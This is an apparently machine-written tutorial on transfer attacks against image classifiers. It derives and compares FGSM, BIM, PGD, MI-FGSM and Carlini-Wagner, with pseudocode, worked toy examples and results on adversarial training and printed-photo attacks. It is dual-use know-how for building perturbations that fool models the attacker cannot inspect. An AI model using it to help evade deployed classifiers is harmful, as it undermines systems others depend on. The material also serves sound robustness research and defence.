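# FGSM, BIM, PGD, MI-FGSM and Carlini-Wagner as components of transfer attacks

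## What a transfer attack is and the part a white-box attack plays in it

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that a model misclassifies it. Most research on the subject uses image classifiers, where the attacker changes pixel values, often too slightly for a viewer to notice. In an extreme case, Carlini and Wagner made Inception v3, a widely used image classifier, mislabel pictures by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel (*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, 2016).

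A transfer attack aims such inputs at a model the attacker cannot inspect. The attacker makes the adversarial example on some other model, to which they have full access, and then submits the finished input to the model they want to fool. The model they want to fool is the target model, and the model they compute on is the surrogate model. (Many papers say "victim" for the target and "source" for the surrogate.)

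The attacker usually runs an existing algorithm on the surrogate, one designed for attacking a model to which the attacker has full access. Five such algorithms are common: the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), the basic iterative method (BIM, which much of the transfer literature calls I-FGSM), projected gradient descent (PGD), the momentum iterative fast gradient sign method (MI-FGSM) and the Carlini-Wagner attack. An algorithm used this way is called the back-end attack.

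### What the attacker can see

In the white-box setting, the attacker knows the model's architecture and parameters and can compute gradients, which measure how much a small change to each pixel would raise or lower the model's loss. In the black-box setting, the attacker has limited access or none. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026), a review of more than a hundred transfer attacks, divides black-box attacks by what the attacker can use. Score-based attacks use the target's numerical outputs to guide their search, decision-based attacks use only its labels, and transfer-based attacks need no contact with the target until the input is ready. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, also puts white-box evasion, black-box evasion and transferability under separate headings.

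Researchers noticed transfer almost as soon as they noticed adversarial examples. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) recounts a 2013 finding by Szegedy and others that classifiers with different architectures, or trained on different subsets of the data, often misclassify the same adversarial example. The finding about training data is more surprising, because if adversarial examples were accidents of one network's training, a network trained on other images ought to classify them correctly. The early evidence came mostly from small datasets. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reported the first extensive study with large models and a large dataset.

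Because adversarial examples can transfer between models, a white-box attack can also be used against a model the attacker can't inspect. Carlini and Wagner assume an attacker with complete access to the target. They defend this as realistic because someone who can only query the target can train a substitute model on its outputs, attack the substitute and transfer the result. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, also assumed full knowledge, mainly so that they could use a single Inception v3 throughout, and expected their results to extend "trivially" to an attacker without that knowledge. They ran no detailed transfer experiments, only a demonstration in which a phone app misclassified printed adversarial images. "Trivially" was too strong, because whether an example transfers depends a good deal on which attack made it.

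### Logits, losses and distances

A classifier computes one number per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits z₁, …, z_K into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

The model predicts the class with the largest logit. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only the differences between logits matter. The difference an attacker cares about most is the logit margin, which is the true class's logit minus the largest logit among the other classes. The model misclassifies the input when this margin is negative.

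Cross-entropy, the usual training loss of a classifier, is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gives to the label:

J(x, y) = −log p_y

Training lowers the loss J, and many attacks raise it by changing the input while the model's weights stay fixed. With two classes, the loss depends only on the margin M, as J = log(1 + exp(−M)), so raising the loss is equivalent to lowering the margin. With a thousand classes, the loss can rise without the margin falling, because cross-entropy depends on every logit while the margin depends on only two.

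"Slightly" means within a budget, written ε, which is the largest change the attacker may make in a stated norm. The L-infinity norm of a change is the largest change to any single coordinate, and the L2 norm is the change's Euclidean length. An L-infinity limit lets every pixel change by a small amount, while an L2 limit lets a few pixels change a lot if the rest barely change.

The norm has to be stated because the same change can have very different sizes in different norms. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, note that a change of ε in each of N coordinates has L-infinity norm ε and L2 norm ε√N. For a colour image of 299 by 299 pixels, √N is about 518. The customary L-infinity budget in transfer work is 16 on the 0–255 pixel scale, or 16/255 when pixel values run from 0 to 1. Kurakin and colleagues stopped at 16 because viewers perceive such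 a change as slight noise, if they perceive it at all. Carlini and Wagner use these norms but concede that none of them really measures what a person sees.

### What counts as success

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model predicts any wrong class, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model predicts a class chosen in advance. On ImageNet, the standard image dataset with 1,000 classes, an untargeted attack can succeed through a minor error, such as Kurakin and colleagues' example of a model mistaking one breed of sled dog for another. Targeted transfer is much harder because the target model has to make the specific mistake the attacker arranged on the surrogate. Liu and colleagues were the first to study it. In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, untargeted attacks run for 10 steps and targeted attacks for 300.

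The attack success rate is the share of adversarial examples that fool a model. Measured on the target model, it is called the transfer rate. Papers calculate this share with different denominators. Wang and colleagues divide by all the adversarial examples. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks* (Gu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) defines a "fooling rate" that divides only by the examples that fooled the surrogate.

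Suppose an attacker makes 1,000 images and 500 of them fool the surrogate. The target is fooled by 200 of those 500 and by 50 of the rest. The first method counts all 1,000 images and gives a transfer rate of 25%, while the second counts only the 500 that fooled the surrogate and gives 40%. An attack that nearly always fools its surrogate scores about the same either way, so the second method mostly raises the scores of attacks that often fail on their own surrogate.

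Under Wang and colleagues' formula, an image that the target misclassifies before the attack counts as a success for the attacker if the target still misclassifies it afterward. Dong and colleagues avoid this by using 1,000 images that all seven of their models classify correctly.

### The choices behind a transfer attack

*Transfer Attacks Revisited* (Mao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) studies attacks on commercial cloud services and divides a transfer attack into three components: the surrogate model, the data the attacker trains it on, and the white-box algorithm.

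To choose a surrogate, an attacker picks an architecture and a depth, and decides whether to start from weights pretrained on a large dataset. The surrogate's training data should ideally resemble the target's, though an attacker usually has far less of it. An attacker who downloads a trained model doesn't choose the data it was trained on. Mao and colleagues try to make up for a small dataset with augmentation (flips, rotations and colour shifts) and adversarial training, which mixes adversarial examples into the training set. They try nine attack algorithms, including FGSM, PGD and Carlini-Wagner. Combining the options gave them 180 settings to test.

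A transfer rate therefore depends on the whole combination of attack, surrogate, data, target and budget. "FGSM transfers better than PGD" is shorthand for a comparison in which only the attack changed, and it's worth checking that the other four stayed the same.

### Two forms of the optimisation problem

The five back-end attacks solve one or the other of two problems, which *AttackBench* (2024), a benchmark of gradient-based attacks, labels fixed-budget and minimum-norm. In the fixed-budget form, the attacker sets ε beforehand and looks for the most damaging input within it:

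maximise J(x′, y) subject to ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

FGSM, BIM, PGD and MI-FGSM all work on this problem. In the minimum-norm form, the error is the requirement and the size of the change is what the attacker tries to reduce:

minimise ‖x′ − x‖ subject to the model misclassifying x′

The targeted Carlini-Wagner attack looks for the smallest perturbation that makes the model output a chosen class. Gradient descent can't handle that constraint directly, because the predicted label stays constant as the input moves and then jumps, so it has no useful gradient. Carlini and Wagner replace the constraint with a penalty computed from the logits, which has a gradient that the attack can follow.

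A fixed-budget attack can keep raising the loss after the surrogate misclassifies the input, as long as the perturbation stays within the budget. A minimum-norm attack stops just past the surrogate's decision boundary, the surface where its predicted class changes. Because the target's boundary is somewhere else, an exact solution to the minimum-norm problem tends to transfer poorly unless the attacker also requires some extra margin.

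Optimisation-based attacks such as Carlini-Wagner are also hard to compare fairly because they cannot explicitly control how far the input moves. Dong and colleagues left them out of their experiments for this lack of control.

The minimum-norm form has an advantage for testing a model's own robustness. If an attack finds the smallest sufficient change for each image, its success rate at any ε is the share of images whose smallest change is no more than ε. Mura, Floris and colleagues (2024), in *HO-FMN*, argue that the resulting curve of success rate against ε is a more complete evaluation than a single fixed-budget figure. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) cites earlier work by Carlini and others showing that a test at one budget can confuse a failed attack with a robust model. The curve is of little help to a transfer attacker, though, because its distances are measured to the surrogate's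 boundary and the attacker has no such curve for the target.

### A toy example

A pair of linear models is enough to follow each attack by hand. Take an input with three features and two possible classes. The surrogate's logit margin is w·x, with w = (3, 1, −2), and the target's is v·x, with v = (2, 2, −1). A negative margin means an error. The input is x = (0.5, 0.3, 0.3), which gives

surrogate: 3(0.5) + 1(0.3) − 2(0.3) = 1.2

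target: 2(0.5) + 2(0.3) − 1(0.3) = 1.3

Both models classify the input correctly. The surrogate gives the true class a probability of about 0.77, for a cross-entropy of 0.26, and the target gives it about 0.79, for a cross-entropy of 0.24. At a margin of zero, the probability would be 0.5 and the cross-entropy 0.69.

The attacker knows the surrogate's weights w and nothing about the target's weights v. Each feature's weight has the same sign in both models, but the surrogate weights the first feature three times as heavily as the second, while the target weights them equally. With only two classes, targeted and untargeted attacks are the same.

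The toy model is linear, so its gradient is the same everywhere and it can't show what happens when an attack follows the curves of a real network's loss. It also has only three features, so an attacker has to change each of them a lot. Goodfellow and colleagues show that if a linear model has n inputs and weights of average size m, changing each input by ε can shift the output by as much as εmn. In an image with hundreds of thousands of pixel values, changes too small to see can therefore add up to a large change in the output.

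### The five attacks side by side

FGSM comes from Goodfellow and colleagues, BIM from Kurakin and colleagues, and MI-FGSM from Dong and colleagues. PGD was already a standard optimisation method when *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made it the usual choice for adversarial training. Carlini and Wagner built their attack to test defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the softened output probabilities of a first. This defence had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%.

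Of the five attacks, only MI-FGSM was originally designed for transfer, and it still needs the gradients of a model the attacker has full access to. The step counts below are the original papers' settings, and later work often uses others. BIM's formula gives 20 steps at a perturbation budget of 16.

| Attack | Year | Norm | Objective | Steps | Original purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 2014 | L-infinity | Raise cross-entropy within the budget | 1 | Fast examples for adversarial training |
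| BIM | 2016 | L-infinity | Same as FGSM | The smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε | Testing whether adversarial images survive printing and photographing |
| PGD | 2017 | L-infinity | Same as FGSM, from a random starting point | 40 on MNIST (handwritten digits); 7 in training and 20 in testing on CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | Adversarial training against a strong attack |
| MI-FGSM | 2017 | L-infinity, with an L2 variant | Same as FGSM, with accumulated gradients | 10 | Better transfer to black-box models |
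| Carlini-Wagner | 2016 | L2, with L0 (number of pixels changed) and L-infinity versions | Smallest change that makes a chosen class win on logits | 10,000 for each of 20 penalty weights | Testing defensive distillation |

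## One step and many steps on the training loss: FGSM, BIM and PGD

FGSM, BIM and PGD are methods for maximizing a model's cross-entropy loss within an L-infinity budget. FGSM computes one gradient and takes one step. BIM takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient before each one, and PGD does the same from a random starting point.

### Deriving FGSM

Write g for the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, ∇ₓJ(x, y). For a small change δ, the loss is roughly

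J(x + δ, y) ≈ J(x, y) + g₁δ₁ + … + gₙδₙ

The attacker may set each δᵢ anywhere between −ε and ε. An L-infinity budget doesn't make the coordinates compete with each other, so the attacker can maximise each term of the sum separately. The best δᵢ is ε where gᵢ is positive and −ε where it is negative. In one line:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, y))

This step is FGSM, and it requires one backward pass through the network. By the linear approximation, it raises the loss by ε(|g₁| + … + |gₙ|). For a targeted attack, the attacker computes the loss for the chosen class and subtracts the step instead of adding it. In both cases, the attacker then clips the result to valid pixel values.

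The sign function discards the size of each gᵢ because the L∞ norm limits each pixel's change separately. Under an L2 budget, a large change to one pixel leaves less for the others, so the best step is proportional to the gradient.

*Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) points out that FGSM gives the exact maximum if the gradient is constant inside the ball. FGSM is also exact for logistic regression, where the gradient changes in length but not direction. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression model to tell 3s from 7s in MNIST. It misclassified 1.6% of the clean digits and 99% after an FGSM step with ε = 0.25 (pixel values run from 0 to 1).

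### The linearity hypothesis

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that one linear step works on deep networks, and not only on logistic regression, because deep networks are nearly linear. The usual guess at the time was that adversarial examples came from the networks' extreme nonlinearity. But engineers build networks from parts that behave almost linearly, such as rectified linear units, because those parts are easier to train. They also carefully tune networks with S-shaped activation functions to keep them in their near-linear range. If a network is that close to linear, a perturbation that is optimal for a linear model should damage it too. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) gives the idea's later name, the "linearity hypothesis".

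The success of FGSM was the main evidence that networks behave almost linearly. Goodfellow and colleagues also moved an image of a 4 back and forth along the FGSM direction. The ten logits changed almost linearly with ε, and the predictions stayed wrong over wide ranges of ε. On this view, adversarial examples fill broad regions, and an attacker only needs a direction that has a positive dot product with the gradient.

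The same picture may explain transfer. If networks trained on the same task all resemble one linear classifier, then a perturbation direction that causes errors in one should cause errors in the others. To test this, Goodfellow and colleagues made adversarial examples on a deep maxout network (its units output the largest of several linear functions) and ran them through a plain softmax classifier. When both models made a mistake, they chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time. For a radial basis function network, which responds only near particular points and is much less linear, the figure was 54.3%. Goodfellow and colleagues concede that the hypothesis does not explain every mistake that transfers.

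Later measurements count against the strict version. A network of rectified linear units is exactly linear within each of many small regions. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that an image and its FGSM counterpart lie in different regions, and that the network is less linear along the FGSM direction than along a random one. A looser version could still hold, since the loss can rise fairly steadily even across many region boundaries.

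But the ImageNet results suggest that the loss doesn't climb steadily for long. Kurakin and colleagues ran FGSM on Inception v3 over all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, with budgets ε from 2 to 128 on the 0–255 scale. A budget of 2 halved the accuracy. Accuracy then hardly changed up to 32, although a linear loss would have kept rising in proportion to ε. It fell almost to zero by 128, but at that budget people couldn't recognise the images either. A single step therefore seems about right very close to the image and increasingly wrong further out.

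### FGSM on the toy example

The surrogate in the toy example has margin w·x with w = (3, 1, −2), and the input is x = (0.5, 0.3, 0.3). With two classes the gradient of the cross-entropy is −(1 − p)w, where p is the probability of the true class. Here p is about 0.77, so

g ≈ −0.23 · (3, 1, −2) = (−0.69, −0.23, 0.46)

The signs are (−1, −1, +1). With ε = 0.3 the adversarial example is

x′ = (0.5 − 0.3, 0.3 − 0.3, 0.3 + 0.3) = (0.2, 0, 0.6)

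surrogate: 3(0.2) + 1(0) − 2(0.6) = −0.6

target: 2(0.2) + 2(0) − 1(0.6) = −0.2

Both margins are negative, so the surrogate misclassifies the example and the attack transfers to the target. The surrogate's cross-entropy rose from 0.26 to 1.04 and the target's from 0.24 to 0.80.

It transfers because the two models' weights agree in sign. An attacker with full access to the target would have taken exactly the same step. The models disagree about how much the second feature matters, but FGSM never uses that information. Compare a step of the same Euclidean length, 0.52, along the gradient itself. It would cut the surrogate's margin by 1.94 instead of 1.8, and the target's by only 1.39 instead of 1.5, because it spends most of its length on a feature that the surrogate overrates. (It would also break the L-infinity budget, moving the first feature by 0.42.)

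Transfer also depends on the budget. The surrogate's margin reaches zero at ε = 0.2 and the target's at ε = 0.26, so an example made with any budget between those values works only on the surrogate.

### Cheap adversarial training

FGSM was a tool for defenders first. Researchers already knew that training a network on adversarial examples made it somewhat more accurate on ordinary data, but they made those examples with L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimiser that was too slow to run inside a training loop. With FGSM, Goodfellow and colleagues could make fresh examples against the current weights at every training step. They trained on the average of two losses:

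½ J(x, y) + ½ J(x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, y)), y)

On MNIST with ε = 0.25, an ordinary maxout network misclassified 89.4% of the FGSM examples made against it, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Adversarial training reduced this error to 17.9%, though confidence on the misclassified examples remained high. The error on clean images also fell, from 0.94% to 0.84%, and to 0.78% with a larger network. A network trained instead on images with ±ε added at random to each pixel still misclassified 86.2% of FGSM examples. Random noise is on average uncorrelated with any particular direction, so it rarely resembles the attack.

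Their other white-box results were similar. At the same budget on MNIST, a shallow softmax classifier had an error rate of 99.9%. On CIFAR-10, a convolutional maxout network had an error rate of 87.15% at ε = 0.1, on preprocessed images whose pixel values had a standard deviation of about 0.5. These budgets are large by later standards. Goodfellow and colleagues justified the MNIST budget by noting that the digits are close to pure black and white, so people can still read them.

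In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) describe two problems with scaling the method up to ImageNet. They called the first "label leaking". They trained Inception v3 on FGSM examples and found that it classified FGSM images at ε = 8 with 88.7% accuracy and clean images with 76.6%. The FGSM formula contains the true label, and the network had apparently learned to infer the label from the perturbation. They recommended using the model's predicted label in the formula instead.

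The second, more serious problem was that training on single-step examples did not protect the model against BIM. They trained another copy on single-step examples that pushed each image towards its least likely class, which avoids the leak. At ε = 16, this raised accuracy on such examples from 29.5% to 73.9%, but accuracy against BIM fell from 25.9% to 23.2%.

### BIM

BIM repeats the FGSM step at a smaller size. In pseudocode, for pixel values from 0 to 255:

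```
x_adv = x
repeat T times:
    g     = gradient of J(x_adv, y) with respect to x_adv
    x_adv = x_adv + α · sign(g)
    clip each value of x_adv to the range x − ε to x + ε
    clip each value of x_adv to the range 0 to 255
return x_adv
```

The first clip keeps the total change within the budget however many steps the attack takes. Kurakin and colleagues used α = 1, so each step changed a pixel by one brightness level. Their formula for the step count was a rule of thumb to let pixels reach the edge of the budget without using too much computation. At ε = 16 it gives 20 steps, so a pixel can move in the wrong direction twice and still end at the edge.

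Transfer papers usually set α = ε/T instead. Wang and colleagues, for instance, take 10 steps of 1.6/255 for a budget of 16/255. The steps then add up to exactly ε, so the first clip has no effect, and a pixel reaches the edge of the allowed region only if its gradient keeps the same sign at every step. Many pixels will stop inside the region. Kurakin and colleagues noticed that BIM did not always end on the edge even with the longer schedule.

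In the companion training study, Inception v3 correctly classified 78.3% of clean images from the full ImageNet validation set. White-box BIM reduced its accuracy to 31.4% at ε = 2 and 25.9% at ε = 16, the latter an error rate of about 74%. Kurakin and colleagues reported FGSM error rates of 63% to 69% for ε between 2 and 32. The gap between the two attacks is much larger in Wang and colleagues' benchmark. At ε = 16/255 on a ResNet-50, FGSM fools the surrogate on 49.2% of images and BIM on 99.6%.

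The two studies used different networks, images and code, and neither study explains the discrepancy. The budget probably did not limit BIM in 2016. Kurakin and colleagues also ran it as a targeted attack on each image's least likely class, with the same α and number of steps, and this reduced accuracy to 0.7% at ε = 16. Adversarial examples therefore existed within the budget for nearly all the images, but raising the loss of the true class failed to find them for about a quarter.

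### The printed photographs

Kurakin and colleagues introduced BIM for an experiment on attacking models through a camera. Until then, attackers had fed their pixels straight into the model. A camera blurs and recolours the image, and it wasn't clear that a perturbation of a few brightness levels would survive this.

They printed clean and adversarial images on an ordinary office printer, photographed the pages with a phone, and used QR codes in the corners to crop each picture automatically. They deliberately didn't control the lighting, distance or angle with any care. Each setting used 102 randomly chosen images. They then computed a destruction rate. Among the images that the model classified correctly when clean and wrongly after the attack, this is the share that it classified correctly again from the photograph. At ε = 16 the results were:

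| Attack | Accuracy before printing | Accuracy on the photographs | Destruction rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 36.3% | 36.4% | 12.5% |
| BIM | 28.4% | 49.0% | 40.4% |
| Iterative, least likely class | 1.0% | 60.0% | 72.2% |

Clean photographs scored between 71% and 80%. The order of the attacks reverses after printing, so the most damaging attack in digital form becomes the least damaging. With about a hundred images per row, a difference of a few points could be due to chance, but these differences are much larger.

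Kurakin and colleagues suggested that iterative attacks rely on subtler patterns, which printing and photographing destroy. Another of their results is consistent with this. They kept only images that fooled the model with at least 80% confidence before printing, expecting these to be the most likely to survive. For FGSM at ε = 16 the destruction rate fell to 5.1%, but for BIM it rose to 60.0%. High confidence from an iterative attack seems to depend on fine adjustments to exact pixel values.

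In tests that applied artificial distortions to 1,000 images, changes in brightness and contrast undid fewer than 5% of the FGSM and BIM examples. Blur, noise and JPEG compression undid far more, with destruction rates that could reach 80% to 90% for the iterative attacks.

Plain FGSM images may have survived printing and photographing partly because of the equipment used. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) followed the same procedure with budgets from 2 to 16 and found that printing destroyed ordinary FGSM and PGD perturbations, so the model classified the photographs correctly. The attacks worked again, often reducing accuracy to zero, when the attacker computed the loss from the model's predictions on the photographs. It's safest to treat the 2016 figures as specific to the one printer, phone and classifier tested.

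### PGD and adversarial training

BIM had shown that a network trained against single steps could remain defenceless against many steps. Mądry and colleagues started from a definition of what the training should achieve:

minimise over θ the average of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of J(x + δ, y; θ) ]

where θ stands for the network's weights. The inner maximisation is the attack, and the outer minimisation is ordinary training on whatever the attack finds. FGSM is a rough one-step answer to the inner problem. If a network reaches a low value on the whole expression, no perturbation within the budget can raise its loss much, whichever attack produced it.

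Danskin's theorem, a classical result in optimisation, gives the gradient of a maximum with respect to θ as the ordinary gradient at the input that attains the maximum. So at each step the trainer attacks the current batch of images, then updates the weights on the attacked images alone. The theorem assumes a smooth loss and an exact maximum, and neither assumption holds for a neural network. Mądry and colleagues argue from their experiments that the method works anyway. *From adversarial examples to training robust models*, a tutorial chapter with code, adds that training seems to go better when the attack solves the inner problem better.

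For the inner problem they chose PGD:

```
best = x
repeat R times:
    x_adv = x + noise, with each value uniform between −ε and ε
    run the T steps of BIM from x_adv, clipping around the original x
    if J(x_adv, y) > J(best, y): best = x_adv
return best
```

The projection in PGD moves any point outside the allowed region to the nearest point inside it. The L-infinity region is a box, so clipping each coordinate separately, as BIM does, gives the nearest point. The R repetitions are restarts, which testers use to look for an input with a higher loss. During training, one start per image is enough because the image gets a new start each time it is used.

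To test how good PGD's maxima are, Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points on each of five MNIST images and five CIFAR-10 images. For any one image, the runs ended about as far apart as random points in the box would be, yet their final losses were nearly the same, with no outliers. From these experiments they conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find much better maxima than PGD, and that a network able to withstand PGD would withstand all such attacks. They acknowledge that isolated higher maxima could exist that gradients do not lead to.

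Their CIFAR-10 results, at ε = 8 on the 0–255 scale, show the difference between one step and many. The table gives the accuracy of the larger of their two networks:

| Training | Clean images | FGSM | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 32.7% | 4.1% | 3.5% |
| Against FGSM | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Against PGD | 87.3% | 56.1% | 50.0% | 45.8% |

Anyone who tested the middle network with FGSM alone would think it almost perfectly robust. It also shows label leaking, since it classifies attacked images more accurately than clean ones. On the PGD-trained network, the advantage of many steps over one shrinks to about ten points.

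On MNIST at ε = 0.3, FGSM reduced an ordinary network's accuracy from 99.2% to 6.4%. The PGD-trained network kept 93.2% accuracy against 40 steps of PGD from one start, 90.4% against 40 steps with 20 restarts, and 89.3% against 100 steps with 20 restarts. Adding restarts at 40 steps therefore lowered accuracy by only 2.8 points, as the similar losses had suggested. Network size also mattered, since small networks trained against PGD predicted the same class for every image.

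### What the random start does

Random starts slightly predate PGD. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) added a small random step before FGSM because the loss is often less smooth right next to a training image than a short distance away, which can make gradients near the image misleading. The random step made the white-box attack stronger on every model tested but hindered transfer. Mądry and colleagues tried the same variant on their ordinary CIFAR-10 network and reduced its accuracy to 25.1%, compared with 32.7% under plain FGSM.

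The tutorial gives another reason to randomize the starting point in adversarial training. If the attack always begins exactly at the data point, the network can learn to make the loss flat there and steep everywhere around it.

*Fast is better than free* (2020) went further and revived FGSM training, with a uniform random start and a full-sized step. Andriushchenko and Flammarion doubted that randomness itself made the difference, as this result seemed to suggest. They proved that a random start followed by one clipped step gives a shorter perturbation on average, in Euclidean length, than plain FGSM, which always goes to a corner of the box. The linear approximation is more accurate for shorter perturbations.

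Shortening the FGSM step, with no randomness, helped about as much as adding a random start. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, training with plain FGSM and stopping at the best moment gave 36.4% accuracy against a strong PGD attack. Adding the random start gave 45.6%, and cutting the step to 7/255 without it gave 45.4%.

They also tested whether it matters that PGD, unlike FGSM, can end inside the box. They moved each PGD perturbation to a corner before training on it, and the resulting network was as robust as one trained on the original perturbations (50.6% against 50.5%). Corners are therefore enough for both attacks, and PGD's extra steps help by finding a better corner.

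How much better depends on the network, and it can change suddenly. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tracked a network during FGSM training. For about the first twenty passes through the data, PGD's average loss was never more than 5% above FGSM's, so one step was nearly as good as many. Around the 23rd pass, the network's accuracy against PGD dropped from 40.1% to zero, while its accuracy against FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. At the same time, gradients at neighbouring points stopped pointing in similar directions, because the loss surface had become more curved, and FGSM's single step no longer went in a useful direction.

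### BIM and PGD on the toy example

The toy surrogate's logit is linear in the input, so as BIM moves the input, p falls and the gradient −(1 − p)w grows, but its signs stay at (−1, −1, +1). Ten steps of 0.03 therefore reach the same corner as FGSM's single step of 0.3. With α = ε/T, BIM gives the same result as FGSM on any model whose gradient keeps its signs along the path, but it computes T gradients instead of one.

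FGSM and BIM can differ only if some coordinate of the gradient changes sign. Suppose the surrogate's margin is 3x₁ + |x₂ − 0.2| − 2x₃, which has a kink at x₂ = 0.2. Lowering x₂ initially reduces the margin, so FGSM lowers x₂ all the way to 0, past the kink, and ends with a margin of −0.4. BIM lowers x₂ to 0.21 and then alternates between 0.18 and 0.21 for the rest of its steps, which gives a margin of −0.58. BIM is therefore the stronger attack on this surrogate. But the target has no such kink, and its margin is −0.2 at FGSM's point and +0.16 at BIM's.

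PGD can do worse than either, even on the original linear surrogate, for a reason that has nothing to do with loss surfaces. A random start may be on the far side of the box from the best corner, up to 2ε away in each coordinate. With α = ε/T the attack can travel only ε. Take a random start that shifts the input by (0.2, −0.1, −0.1):

| Attack, ε = 0.3 | Final input | Surrogate margin | Target margin |
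|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | (0.2, 0, 0.6) | −0.6 | −0.2 |
| BIM, 10 steps of 0.03 | (0.2, 0, 0.6) | −0.6 | −0.2 |
| PGD, 10 steps of 0.03 | (0.4, 0, 0.5) | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| PGD, 10 steps of 0.06 | (0.2, 0, 0.6) | −0.6 | −0.2 |

With steps of 0.03, PGD fails to fool even the surrogate. On a linear loss, each coordinate has an even chance of reaching the edge of the box, and PGD changes the margin by three quarters as much as FGSM does, averaged over all starts. The average margin would then be −0.15 on the toy surrogate and +0.175 on the target. Doubling the step size fixes this, because the attack can then cross the whole box from any start.

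Settings used in practice differ in whether the steps can cross the whole box. The MNIST attack of Mądry and colleagues takes 40 steps of 0.01, a total of 0.4, in a box 0.6 wide. If the loss were linear, a third of the pixels would stop short of the edge (ignoring the limits on pixel values). On CIFAR-10, seven steps of 2 cover 14 of a possible 16, and 20 steps are enough to cross the box. Adding a random start to BIM with α = ε/T and calling the result PGD handicaps the attack, because its steps total only ε, half the width of the box. Part of any difference that a transfer experiment then measures between BIM and PGD comes from this shortfall.

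### Two names for nearly the same attack

Under an L-infinity budget, the update loops of BIM and PGD differ only in that BIM starts at the original image and PGD starts at a random point near it. PGD can also be restarted, which makes sense only because its start is random. Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018) describe the difference the same way in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* and complain that the name PGD is confusing. "Projected gradient descent" had long had a much more general meaning in optimisation, and BIM also follows a gradient and projects.

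The name PGD is also arguably inaccurate, because a projected gradient step would add a multiple of the gradient, and these attacks add its sign. The lecture notes *Mathematics of Data* (Cevher, 2024) describe the method used in practice as several steps of FGSM. Mądry and colleagues used the sign because it made the step size easier to choose.

The literature doesn't use the names BIM and PGD consistently. *AuxBlocks* (2019) explicitly uses "PGD" for what others call BIM. *An Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness under Transfer Learning* (2019) gives BIM's formula but calls it PGD and credits it to Kurakin and colleagues. *TabAttackBench* (2025) distinguishes the two but describes BIM as lacking "explicit projection steps", although BIM's clipping is the projection. In the tutorial's code, the random start in the PGD function is off by default, so a reader who uses the default settings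 is running BIM.

In their study of cloud services, Mao and colleagues report transfer results for "PGD" that are actually BIM results, because they removed the random start from their PGD code to compare it directly with FGSM.

Mao and colleagues took their code from DEEPSEC, a library of attacks and defences whose history shows that even a one-line attack can go wrong in practice. The original DEEPSEC paper reported that, on MNIST at ε = 0.3, FGSM succeeded on 30.4% of images, BIM on 75.6% and PGD on 82.4%. Carlini (2019), in *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis*, reimplemented FGSM, ran it on the same model and got 66%. Earlier work had reported 100% for the iterative attacks. Carlini also ran DEEPSEC's FGSM code 16 times and found that its success rate varied with a standard deviation of 6.8 percentage points, although FGSM as Goodfellow and colleagues defined it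 involves no randomness. Mao and colleagues used a later version, in which DEEPSEC's developers had fixed problems with numerical stability.

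## Adding momentum: MI-FGSM and its successors

BIM and PGD choose each step from the current gradient alone. If a pixel's gradient keeps changing sign, the pixel moves back and forth and ends close to where it began. MI-FGSM steps in the direction of a running sum of the gradients. People who train neural networks have long used this technique, called momentum, to get past small bumps and narrow valleys in the loss.

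Dong and colleagues introduced momentum to attacks because they wanted one that fooled its surrogate as reliably as BIM and still transferred. FGSM underfits the surrogate because it uses a single gradient for the whole perturbation budget, while BIM overfits by following every local detail of the surrogate's loss to maxima that other models may not share.

### The update line by line

In the notation used for BIM, with m for the running sum:

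```
x_adv = x;  m = 0;  α = ε / T
repeat T times:
    g     = gradient of J(x_adv, y) with respect to x_adv
    m     = μ · m + g / (|g₁| + … + |gₙ|)
    x_adv = x_adv + α · sign(m)
    clip each value of x_adv to the range x − ε to x + ε
    clip each value of x_adv to the range 0 to 255
return x_adv
```

The gradient line is the same as in BIM, so the two attacks cost the same: one backward pass per step.

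The next line first divides the gradient by its L1 norm, the sum of its absolute values. BIM doesn't need this because the sign function discards the gradient's size, but MI-FGSM sums gradients across steps, and Dong and colleagues noticed that their sizes varied. In the two-class case, one reason is that the gradient is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the surrogate assigns to the true class. If the surrogate starts out 99% confident in the true class, this factor is 0.01 at the first step and more than 0.5 once the surrogate misclassifies the image. Without normalisation, the late gradients would outweigh the first by more than fifty to one. Dong and colleagues say any other norm would also work.

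The decay factor μ sets how much of the old sum the attack keeps at each step. With μ = 0, it keeps none, and the attack is BIM. With μ = 1, the usual setting, m is the plain sum of all the normalised gradients.

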